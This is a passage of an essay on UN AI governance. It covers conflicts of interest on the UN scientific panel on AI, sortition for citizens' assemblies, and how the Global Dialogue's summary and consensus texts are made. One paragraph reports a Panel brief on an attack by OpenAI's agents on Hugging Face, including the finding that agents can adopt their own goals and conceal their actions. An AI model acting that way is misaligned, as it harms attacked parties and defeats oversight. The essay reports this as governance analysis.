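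The academics also don't always work in their home countries. At least seven members work mainly in the United States, including those from Iran, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal, who all teach at universities there. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, the most that the rules allow. Someone who has moved abroad may still understand her home country's problems better than most, so the regional balance is real, but weaker than a list of 37 countries suggests.

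Panel members are unpaid, which probably also affects who serves. Under the resolution, members are expected to take a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. Doing this for three years is easier for people whose employers will keep paying their salaries, which large companies and rich universities can afford to do.

### Serving in a personal capacity

Members do not represent their employers or governments. At the Panel's first meeting in March 2026, Guterres told them that their assessments should be independent of "any government, company or institution, including the United Nations" (*AI panel races against time*, 2026). Even if a member who works for a company takes this instruction seriously, the public may still see her as speaking for the company.

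At an event in New York on 21 September, a journalist asked Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind about a former Anthropic employee's warning that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, she replied that scientists should work out what they do and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral's employer is a poor explanation of her answer, although an AI company might well like it. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also called for a less heated discussion at the event, and neither works for a large developer.

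In the preamble to its regulation on the AI Act's scientific panel, the European Union (2025) states that experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. That standard would exclude the five UN Panel members who work for large companies, and might exclude some of the founders.

The resolution lets the Panel consult outside experts informally, so it could learn much about how developers train and test their models without giving company employees seats. That knowledge is the usual argument for including them, but a better one may be that membership is public. Barral and Nickel are publicly known to be on the Panel, and both had to disclose their interests to join, whereas an informal conversation with an outside expert may leave no public record.

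The High-level Advisory Body of 2023–24, which recommended creating the Panel, was also a mixed group whose members served in a personal capacity. Its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), states that members broadly agree with the findings but do not have to endorse every point. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) repeats this disclaimer almost word for word. The Advisory Body recommended policies and institutions, so an employee of a regulated company would have had an obvious stake in its conclusions. The Panel, by contrast, summarises research and should leave policy to governments. This reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because a finding that a risk is small also makes rules less likely.

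### Declarations that the public cannot read

The resolution required candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones. Members must keep these declarations up to date, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish them. It also does not name anyone to review them or say when members must recuse themselves from a discussion.

Oweke attributes such gaps to political expediency, arguing that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest. The UN Panel has no plenary. Its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, whom the members elect from among themselves, have to write and apply the rules. This gives governments less opportunity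 to interfere, but it also means that the Panel's leaders set the limits on their own conflicts of interest.

The most detailed criticism of these arrangements appeared in July 2026, as the Panel presented its preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the Panel is asking the public to trust its members as scientists without showing how it secures their independence. The five researchers, all at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab in Sweden, point to the lack of published declarations by individual members. They also want to know how the Panel chose its priorities. In their view, the report gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and this emphasis mirrors the research interests of some of its most prominent members. (They have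 a related complaint about the Panel's reliance on evidence from developers.)

Tucker and colleagues write that the missing information "is not evidence of capture" and that they do not doubt the members' integrity. Carpenter and Moss would agree, since a missing declaration does not show that anyone shifted the Panel's findings, let alone that a company caused the shift. But declarations are one of the few things outsiders could check, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether a sympathetic paragraph about a company came from someone the company funds.

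Virginia Dignum, one of the Panel's critics, was a member of the High-level Advisory Body, so she helped to propose the institution she now criticises. This could bias her in either direction, since she might want the Panel to succeed or might be disappointed that governments did not build it as she had hoped. The article discloses her role, so its readers can take both possibilities into account. The Panel's readers should be able to do the same for its members.

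Publishing the declarations might also help the Panel, because members without conflicts currently have no easy way to show that they have none. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers the study panels of a global network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report no matter how competent the panel is.

### Donors and the secretariat

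The General Assembly asked for the Panel's staff support to come from "existing resources", and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. According to a UN transcript, a South African journalist told Guterres at a press conference that there were no existing resources, since the UN expected to run out of money by July. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be many ways to fund work of such global interest.

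The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues describe the Omidyar fund as a private fund rooted in technology wealth. They object that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from support in kind. The report may fall short of the resolution, which calls for voluntary "contributions that are made public", because it names the contributors without saying what they contributed.

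The amounts matter because a donor's influence depends largely on what would happen if it left. The Panel can risk annoying Spain if Spain pays 5% of the costs, but if one donor pays 80%, the secretariat will worry about its reaction even if the donor never asks for anything. Tucker and colleagues therefore recommend pooling contributions, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report. Their own article names funders without giving amounts. The AI Policy Lab has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. It is reasonable to expect more disclosure from a body that advises 193 governments than from a university laboratory.

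The UN technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, which reviewed the applications, also support the Panel's secretariat. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates the secretariat with the technology office, and the other two organisations also provide staff. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted the technology office to run the secretariat, partly because UN agencies compete for money and mandates and sometimes give self-serving advice. They wanted UN staff to handle administration and logistics and leave the substance to the experts.

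Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the Panel's scientific work because the technology office has policy aims. Gill does advocate international cooperation, telling Goldberg in an interview in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that it could make national approaches to AI "stronger, more compatible with each other, and more effective". This is a mild position to be expected from a UN envoy, but it would be awkward for him if the Panel found that cooperation had achieved little.

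The UN says in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. If so, the Panel has a protection that the IPCC lacks, since governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. But the FAQ also allows the secretariat to give "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it, and forty unpaid experts who meet mostly online may ask for it often.

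### What has changed since July

In September, the British news outlet Byline Times claimed that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). The UN's reported acknowledgement of "conflicts" could mean that a member declared a tie and stepped back from the relevant work, as the rules intend, or that nobody dealt with the tie and the rules failed.

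Four days before that article appeared, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face. The Panel concluded that the immediate lesson was a neglect of basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The assessment was not lenient toward OpenAI, but that does not rule out other conflicts of interest. An employee of Google DeepMind or Meta who works on such a brief is assessing a competitor and might be too harsh.

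The Panel held its second meeting in Barbados in November, alongside a summit on AI safety that Guterres co-chaired. *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, mentions no new rules on interests, but it is mainly about what an Emirati minister said at the summit. There is no clear sign that the Panel has adopted the proposals by Tucker and colleagues or replied to them in detail.

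### Three ways to handle interests

Tucker and colleagues point to three models the Panel could follow for handling experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. At the IPCC, experts disclose their interests in confidence and a standing committee reviews them.

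Suppose a professor on the UN Panel runs a laboratory that gets free computing time from a developer, and she is also discussing a job with the same company.

If a developer gives computing time to a professor's laboratory, a public database of members' interests would probably reveal it, provided that members must declare support for their laboratories as well as personal income. Journalists and other researchers could then compare her declaration with the developer's announcements and look for patterns across the Panel, such as one company supporting six members. The database would probably not show that she is discussing a job outside her university, because few people would announce publicly that they might leave. Publishing a conflict also does not by itself stop the professor from drafting the chapter on that developer's models.

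Disclosure before a meeting is better suited to stopping an expert with a conflict of interest from writing the affected chapter. Members answer a narrower question, whether anything they have or do bears on the meeting's subject, while the chair can still give the chapter to someone else. But it works best for committees that meet to decide a particular question. The UN Panel works all year and can issue a brief whenever it sees a need, so a declaration made in March may be out of date by September. Disclosure before each meeting may also miss a relationship that seems minor each time but becomes significant over three years.

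The professor is most likely to tell a confidential committee about the job. The committee can also question her and judge how serious the conflict is, which a database cannot do. But outsiders have to trust the committee. If its members are colleagues who depend on similar funding, they may consider the computing time normal, and nobody else will have the chance to disagree. Outsiders also cannot spot anything she left out.

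Omissions are a problem for every system that relies on people to declare their own interests. UN Watch (2026), a campaign group that is highly critical of the UN's human rights experts, compared those experts' annual disclosures with US tax filings and grant records. It claims to have found about $88 million in outside support, $11.8 million of which the experts had not disclosed. The group is not impartial, and its total includes estimates for in-kind support. But its method is good, though it only works if the declarations are public. Much of the money went through universities and other organisations, as AI companies' support for academic research often does.

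Tucker and colleagues propose combining public declarations with a standing committee and rules on recusal. This seems right to me, but I would also let members tell the committee in confidence about matters such as talks about a new job, and have the committee publish its decision even when it withholds the reason. The UN could adopt this system without losing much expertise. If all five employees of large companies stayed out of drafting and approving a chapter on frontier models, 35 members would remain, and the five could still answer questions about how their companies work.

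None of these systems deals well with intellectual commitments. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about loss of control, or dismissing it, may have no financial interest to declare and still find it very hard to change her mind, and she cannot recuse herself from her own field. The best remedy is probably to put people who disagree with her on the same drafting team, which Tucker and colleagues also recommend.

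## Choosing citizens by lottery

A citizens' assembly is a deliberative body whose members are chosen from the general public by lottery, a method called sortition. The lottery usually includes quotas so that the group resembles the population. Experts on a panel, by contrast, have to be chosen by somebody, and they bring funders, careers and settled opinions with them. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that two assemblies commissioned by Ireland's parliament led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

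If seats are filled at random, nobody can buy one, lobby for one or appoint a friend to one. In *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia compares an assembly to a legislature whose members have all agreed not to seek another term, which frees them from parties and outside interests. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) cites a narrower argument by the philosophers Dowlen and Stone that, when several choices are equally acceptable, a lottery prevents anyone from choosing between them for illicit reasons. Applicants to the UN Panel cannot tell why someone else got a seat, but in a fair lottery they would know it was chance.

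### From invitations to a panel

Organisers usually start by inviting thousands of randomly chosen people. In some countries they first draw cities and then residents, and *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers methods for drawing the cities, tested on data from a German assembly on nutrition. The people who accept form a pool of volunteers that rarely resembles the population, because some groups, such as graduates, are more likely to accept. Organisers correct for this with quotas, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.

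Quotas make the volunteers' chances unequal. Suppose ten people volunteer for two seats, and nine of them are graduates. A simple draw would give each person a 1 in 5 chance. If the organisers reserve one seat for a non-graduate, the only non-graduate is certain to get it, and each graduate has a 1 in 9 chance. No method of drawing can fix this. The organisers would need more volunteers without degrees.

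When quotas overlap, organisers have some choice. Suppose the two seats must go to one woman and one man, and to one graduate and one non-graduate. The pool contains six female graduates, two female non-graduates, two male graduates and one male non-graduate. A valid pair is either a female graduate with the male non-graduate (six pairs) or a female non-graduate with a male graduate (four pairs).

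| Volunteers | Chance if all ten pairs are equally likely | Chance if the lowest is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Six female graduates | 10% each | 12.5% each |
| One male non-graduate | 60% | 75% |
| Two female non-graduates | 20% each | 12.5% each |
| Two male graduates | 20% each | 12.5% each |

To get the last column, let *p* be the probability of drawing a pair that includes a female graduate. Each female graduate has a chance of *p*/6, and each of the four people in the bottom two rows has a chance of (1 − *p*)/2. Raising *p* increases the first chance and reduces the second, so the lowest chance is highest when the two are equal, at *p* = 3/4.

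LEXIMIN, the algorithm of Flanigan and colleagues, does this for real pools by raising the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. A real pool has too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and works out the fairest probabilities for drawing among them. It then searches for another panel that would make the chances fairer, adds it and recalculates. When no further panel would help, it draws one from the list using the calculated probabilities.

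The researchers compared LEXIMIN with an older algorithm, LEGACY, which fills the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seem unlikely to cause a quota problem later. In a pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance of selection was 6.4%, but LEGACY gave at least one person a chance of no more than 0.03%. LEXIMIN raised the minimum to 2.6%. Across ten real pools, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of what everyone would have had in a draw without quotas. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation co-founded by one of the paper's authors, switched from LEGACY to LEXIMIN and had used it to select more than 40 panels by June 2021.

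LEXIMIN's main weakness is that it does not limit how high the highest chances become, so volunteers can gain a lot by lying about themselves. In the table, one of the two male graduates could raise his chance from 12.5% to 37.5% by claiming to have no degree. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) cites work showing that volunteers can sometimes guarantee themselves a seat this way. A developer could in principle coach friendly volunteers to lie, though the volunteers would first need an invitation, and organisers could ask for documents.

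*Maximally Random Sortition* proposes making every valid panel equally likely, as in the table's middle column. This gives the same result as drawing random groups until one meets the quotas, a method that is easy to explain but would take far too long without a clever algorithm. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) instead address the problem that the public cannot see whether a computer's draw was honest. They propose preparing a list of valid panels and picking one in a lottery with equal odds, which an audience could watch.

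These methods are fair to the volunteers, but the volunteers may still differ from everyone else. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, objects that volunteers are usually very unrepresentative and doubts that quotas make up for it. The objection is reasonable, because quotas can correct only for characteristics that the organisers measure. An assembly on AI might have the right mix of ages and incomes and still consist mostly of people who find AI exciting or frightening.

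### A lottery for the whole world

The first global citizens' assembly met online from October to December 2021 to consider how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". Ninety-eight people took part in 20 sessions totalling 68 hours, according to the Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*. A 2021 National Observer article, *Global citizens’ assembly will have a voice at COP26*, put the funding at nearly $1 million, or about $10,000 per member. The Scottish government and the European Climate Foundation were among the funders.

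Nobody has a list of the world's residents, so the organisers chose places by lottery. The Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains that a computer picked 100 points on the map using population data from NASA. China and India got 18 points each and the United States got five. None fell in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change. This was to be expected, because a country of one million people would get a point in only about one in 80 such lotteries. A global assembly on AI that used the same method would also miss most small states.

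A local organisation near each point recruited several candidates, and a second lottery chose one per place from a total pool of 675. The recruitment step removed much of the randomness. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and candidates, but *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) found that some recruiters had chosen people they knew from language courses or civil society work, and others called their candidates friends. The recruiters had practical reasons, as pandemic rules prevented many from knocking on doors and one in Latin America thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street.

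The assembly nonetheless matched the world's population closely on the characteristics the organisers measured. Half its members were women, and 32% did not consider climate change a global crisis, against a target of 33%. But someone who knew a local charity had a much better chance of joining than a neighbour who did not, a difference the quotas could not measure.

The members wrote a declaration for COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Guterres endorsed the assembly, and it got speaking slots at five events in the zone for accredited participants, but no public authority had commissioned it and it had no agreed route into the negotiations. Two of the organisers later wrote that it probably had limited impact on the conference. The clearest effects were on the members, who learned a great deal and felt more confident discussing climate change.

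Curato had chaired an advisory committee for the organisers, and she and two of her co-authors had a small grant from the European Climate Foundation, which also helped fund the assembly. The report mentions both ties and is quite critical, so they do not seem to have made it lenient.

### Plans for AI

In 2024 Tim Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, listed five ways to involve citizens in global AI governance:

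- Regional panels could comment on scientific reports or send delegates to summits.
- A global assembly could be chosen by lottery, with self-organised local assemblies alongside it.
- Local groups could hold discussions within a common framework and combine their findings.
- Online platforms could gather views from very large numbers of people.
- An expert body could pay existing assemblies to discuss AI, for example by asking a standing climate assembly about its environmental effects.

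A coalition launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025 planned both local discussions and a global deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they discuss a subject. According to Democracy Without Borders, the coalition hoped to involve 10,000 citizens from over 100 countries in 2025–26, but it is unclear whether the poll took place. Patel and Wilson called for a permanent global assembly on AI in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025). They noted that such an institution was already being set up, but that it would focus on climate first. By March 2026 a global assembly on climate and food security had finished its international sessions, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

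The campaign Citizens' Track on AI has also asked the UN for a formal connection to public deliberations. It released a white paper on 6 July 2026, the opening day of the Global Dialogue, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The paper's main request is for "docking points" at which the people running UN meetings and AI summits would consider the results of those deliberations, according to Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Later that month the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue.

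### Deliberation that companies pay for

AI companies have consulted the public without waiting for the UN. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A survey company recruited them to resemble the US population. Participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, so the exercise was closer to a poll than an assembly. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and found it less biased than one trained on the company's own list, with similar scores in language and mathematics. Anthropic kept its own list for its products but later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

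OpenAI's non-profit arm gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said in advance that the results would not bind the company. It later set up a team to continue the work.

Meta paid for a process closer to real deliberation. In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll for the company with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After discussing chatbots in small groups, majorities accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as users knew. This result suited Meta, but it may also be what informed people think. Stanford's involvement makes it more credible than a company survey, though Meta remained free to decide what to do with it.

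### Influence after the draw

A sponsor can influence an assembly most easily by choosing its question. Meta's participants discussed how chatbots should behave, but not how quickly the company should build more powerful ones. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues that public consultation will bring AI into line with what society expects and also "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Rose works for IBM but writes in a personal capacity. A sponsor that mainly wants adoption might ask citizens how to introduce a system, but not whether to introduce it. One remedy is to let members change the question, and Curato and colleagues similarly recommend setting the agenda more democratically.

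Experts can also narrow a broad question when they prepare the evidence. A committee of nine experts advised the Global Assembly on the question, the witnesses and the briefing materials. The committee decided to concentrate on what the world could do in the next five years, so it set aside "degrowth", the idea that rich economies should shrink, in favour of topics such as overconsumption. It also paid much more attention to cutting emissions than to adapting to a warmer climate.

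The members' discussions had the same gaps. Curato and colleagues heard no fundamental criticism of capitalism, little about adaptation and no climate denial, even though about a third of the members had said when recruited that climate change was not a global crisis. The evaluators suspect the experts' choices partly explain this, but they cannot prove it. Many members felt they had known too little to answer the recruitment question properly, and some might have changed their minds.

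Defenders of citizens' assemblies often answer such worries by proposing a balanced advisory board. The Global Assembly's committee was fairly balanced by gender and region, but its members largely agreed about how to tackle climate change. A board for an assembly on AI would therefore need regional balance and also members who disagree about AI, for instance about whether to slow its development. It would also need members who understand frontier models, and many such experts work for developers or depend on them for access to the models.

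Facilitators can influence members without meaning to. Many Global Assembly members saw the sessions as a class and the facilitators as teachers. Some facilitators gave their own interpretations of the evidence, and a few brought in their own values. Most of the expert testimony was pre-recorded, and members could question experts in only one plenary session. Curato and colleagues recommend having experts available in the small groups and teaching members how to challenge evidence. This would help, although a member who left school at 12 might still find it hard to contradict a professor.

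The sponsor can still ignore the panel's recommendations. After a three-month process that included discussions of AI, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. The Commission said that the proposals would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, but this did not commit it to adopting any of them. Defenders of such panels therefore want sponsors to commit in advance to publishing a response to each recommendation, which would at least make a refusal visible.

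John Dryzek, a theorist of deliberative democracy who wrote the foreword to the evaluation, argues that critics should compare a global assembly with the other ways citizens can take part in global governance. Most of these are worse, since UN consultations have often achieved little and the campaign groups that attend international meetings come disproportionately from rich countries. This is a good reason to keep trying assemblies, but it does not show that they resist capture.

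Davies and his co-authors claim that participation makes governance more resilient to capture. The Global Assembly is weak evidence for this, because it had so little influence on governments that companies and states had hardly any reason to capture it. If the UN creates channels for citizens' recommendations on AI, developers and governments will have more reason to care who writes the question and who sits on the advisory board.

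## How discussion becomes an official text

Several thousand people attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Two ambassadors wrote an 18-page summary of it, which governments can now cite. Turning discussion into an official text involves setting the agenda, choosing the speakers, writing a draft, handling comments and approving the result, and whoever does each step can change what ends up in the text.

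### Setting the agenda

The General Assembly's resolution gave the Dialogue seven themes. The President of the Assembly then appointed two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who sorted the themes into four clusters in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*:

- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
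- capacity-building in poorer countries, together with open-source software, data and models;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of different countries' rules;
- human rights, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight.

The United Nations says the clusters did not reopen the seven themes, but they did affect how much time each theme got. The draft gave every cluster one two-hour session, so the broad implications of AI had a full session, while safety shared one.

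Between the draft and the meeting, the safety cluster's subtitle changed from "responsible and interoperable approaches" to "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", and the first cluster's subtitle grew from three dimensions of AI to the six in the resolution. Both changes brought the subtitles closer to wording that governments had already adopted. This is a safe choice for a chair because few diplomats will object to wording their own government has already accepted.

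Consultations began in January, and 1,532 written submissions had arrived by the end of April. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. Aneja and Gupta, from the Indian organisation Digital Futures Lab, praise the co-chairs for asking how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing meetings.

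Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their submissions, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The co-chairs therefore had to decide how much weight to give each group. The UN has put the submissions online, so outsiders could compare them with the agenda, but that would not explain the co-chairs' choices. Participants in a meeting described in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for more transparency about those choices.

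### Speaking time

When the UN launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025, it mixed companies and civil society groups in with the government speakers. Each delegation had three minutes to speak, a group of states had five, and the microphone switched off automatically when time ran out, according to the United Nations' *Concept Note High level Multi Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue* (2025).

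The draft programme for Geneva reserved three hours of the second afternoon for plenary sessions that mixed governments with other participants. In the final programme, listed with the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, government statements took up half of that time. The chair began with the speakers remaining on the previous day's list.

At three minutes each, 163 delegations would need more than eight hours. If the first day followed the draft schedule, the government sessions lasted about four hours, enough for 80 statements. States could save time by speaking through a regional group, and many had a group to speak for them. But López still told the closing session that she hoped there would be more time to listen to all the speakers.

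The thematic sessions were meant to be more conversational. A government representative and a non-government representative co-chaired each one, and a panel discussion came before remarks from the floor. But speakers from the floor had to sign up in advance. The draft schedule also put the sessions on safety and human rights at the same time, so a government with one delegate would have had to choose between them.

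Civil society groups complained afterwards that they had few chances to engage governments directly and that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance*. Prepared statements are partly to blame for the lack of direct engagement. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! commentary by three legal scholars, observes that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues", and a speaker who wrote her remarks a week earlier cannot reply to the person before her.

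### How many people came

Published attendance figures differ by a factor of almost two.

| People | Countries | Where the figure comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 4,200 | Nearly 170 | Tammsaar's closing speech | Registered participants |
| Over 3,000 | 163 | The UN's later account | Apparently those who attended |
| 2,200 | Over 100 | Global Network Initiative, reporting the co-chairs' remarks | Unclear |

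Tammsaar said "registered participants", but other accounts soon dropped the word "registered". EJIL: Talk! writes that the meeting brought together more than 4,200 people, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, an article from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the same number and "more than 170 countries". In its later account, the UN reports 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. It doesn't say how it counted them, but the most natural reading is that about seven in ten registrants attended. The figure of 2,200 might be an early count or a mistake.

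For most purposes, the figure to use is 163 countries. About 84% of the UN's members sent someone, far more than have joined any other forum on AI, but the figure doesn't show which countries were missing. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as having stayed outside the Dialogue or on its edges, and the absence of the country with the most leading developers matters more than that of 20 small states.

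Money also affected who could attend. The UN says three foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry supported selected participants from developing countries. The Dialogue's joint secretariat, made up of UN offices and agencies, chose the recipients.

### What the co-chairs wrote

In his closing speech, Tammsaar promised a summary that would reflect "both the convergence and the diversity of views expressed". The summary came out nine weeks later, on 8 September. CADE gave its piece on the release a somewhat impatient title, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

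The UN calls the main conclusions the co-chairs' "own observations" and says the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, so no government had a right to strike out a sentence. The co-chairs still had reasons to be careful, because they were serving ambassadors who would need other missions' cooperation on other subjects.

They found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

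1. AI holds great promise, provided that its opportunities are weighed against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
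4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work together.

Capacity appears in the first two points. None of the four is mainly about the safety of advanced AI systems, although safety had its own cluster and was the top priority of most non-government groups. The list is closer to what governments asked for in the consultation than to what the other groups asked for. It could still be accurate, since governments may agree about training and computing power and disagree about safety. But someone who reads only the four points would not learn that most of the other groups put safety first.

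The third point is also weaker than it looks. EJIL: Talk! searched the written statements and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. The analysis concludes that a human rights approach divides governments. However, governments that did not mention human rights did not necessarily oppose their inclusion, and the Assembly had adopted human rights as one of the seven themes without a vote. "Convergence" can therefore describe a position that some governments pressed for and others did not address.

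The last point is true enough, but it also suits the UN, whose staff supported the co-chairs. It also says that cooperation is needed "to identify areas of possible convergence", which is an odd point of agreement because it means governments still have to work out what they might agree on.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the summary elsewhere acknowledges disagreement over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of the subject. None of the four points names a company or a government, or specifies who should do what by when.

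Aneja and Gupta had made a similar complaint about the Dialogue itself three weeks before the summary appeared. They wrote that speakers discussed harms without identifying who was responsible, and said little about military use or domestic surveillance. They also objected to the assumption that more access to AI is always good. In their view, researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms, but there is no mechanism for turning that evidence into obligations.

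Civil society groups try to influence the wording too. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asked for the summary of one thematic session to reaffirm the mandate of the UN's human rights office. A public request like this is at least easier to trace than a private one. Anyone who attends a meeting has an incentive to influence its summary, and a chair may find a prepared sentence useful.

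### Four ways to finish a text

The co-chairs could write freely because this kind of summary commits nobody to anything. International bodies commonly produce texts in three other ways, and each gives a different group control over the wording.

| Output | Who has the final say | What an unhappy government can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | The chairs | Complain | Global Dialogue, 2026 |
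| Consensus text | All the governments | Block it, or bargain for changes | The resolution that created the Dialogue |
| Independent report | The authors | Send comments | International AI Safety Report |
| Summary approved line by line | Governments, within limits set by the authors' evidence | Hold up a sentence | Climate panel's summaries for policymakers |

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will add a consensus text to the chairs' summary. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, need the agreed "common understandings" in time for a UN review of digital cooperation that September.

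Before the first Dialogue, Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested a more ambitious text, a global roadmap with annexes for governments to negotiate and carry out. This would be more useful in practice than a list of observations, but governments would fight much harder over it. The organisation's later *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it difficult to agree on more than what every country will accept.

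### The arithmetic of consensus

A text passes by consensus if no government objects. Suppose that each of the UN's 193 members has a 1% chance of objecting to a text, and that each decides independently. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99 multiplied by itself 193 times:

0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.14

So a text that each government is 99% likely to accept would pass unopposed only about 14% of the time. This figure depends heavily on the group's size and how controversial the text is.

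| Number of states | Each objects with a chance of 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 38 (WAICO's founding members) | 96% | 68% | 14% |
| 193 | 82% | 14% | 0.005% |

Longer texts are less likely to pass when a single objection can block them. If each of the 193 states has a 0.1% chance of objecting to any given sentence, a one-sentence text passes about 82% of the time and a ten-sentence text about 14%.

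In practice, governments' objections are not independent, because governments coordinate in blocs. If 130 of the 193 always decided together, the chance of a text passing at a 1% objection rate would rise from 14% to about 53%. Governments also differ greatly in how often they object. If 190 states never objected and the other three each did so half the time, the text would pass 12.5% of the time, almost the same as in the first example, but a chair would need to win over only three governments.

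The calculation also assumes that the text stays the same. In practice, chairs ask members which sentences will cause trouble, then remove them or make them vaguer. This is why the General Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote, including the one that created the Dialogue and the UN Panel. Requiring consensus seldom prevents a text from appearing, but the text usually loses the sentences that somebody disliked, and readers of the final version cannot see who objected.

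### Line by line at the climate panel

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, combines consensus with expert authorship. Scientists write a long report, which other experts and governments review in several rounds. The authors then draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates meet for about a week and go through this summary sentence by sentence, with the authors in the room. The authors can refuse a change that the full report doesn't support. Governments accept the full report without editing it.

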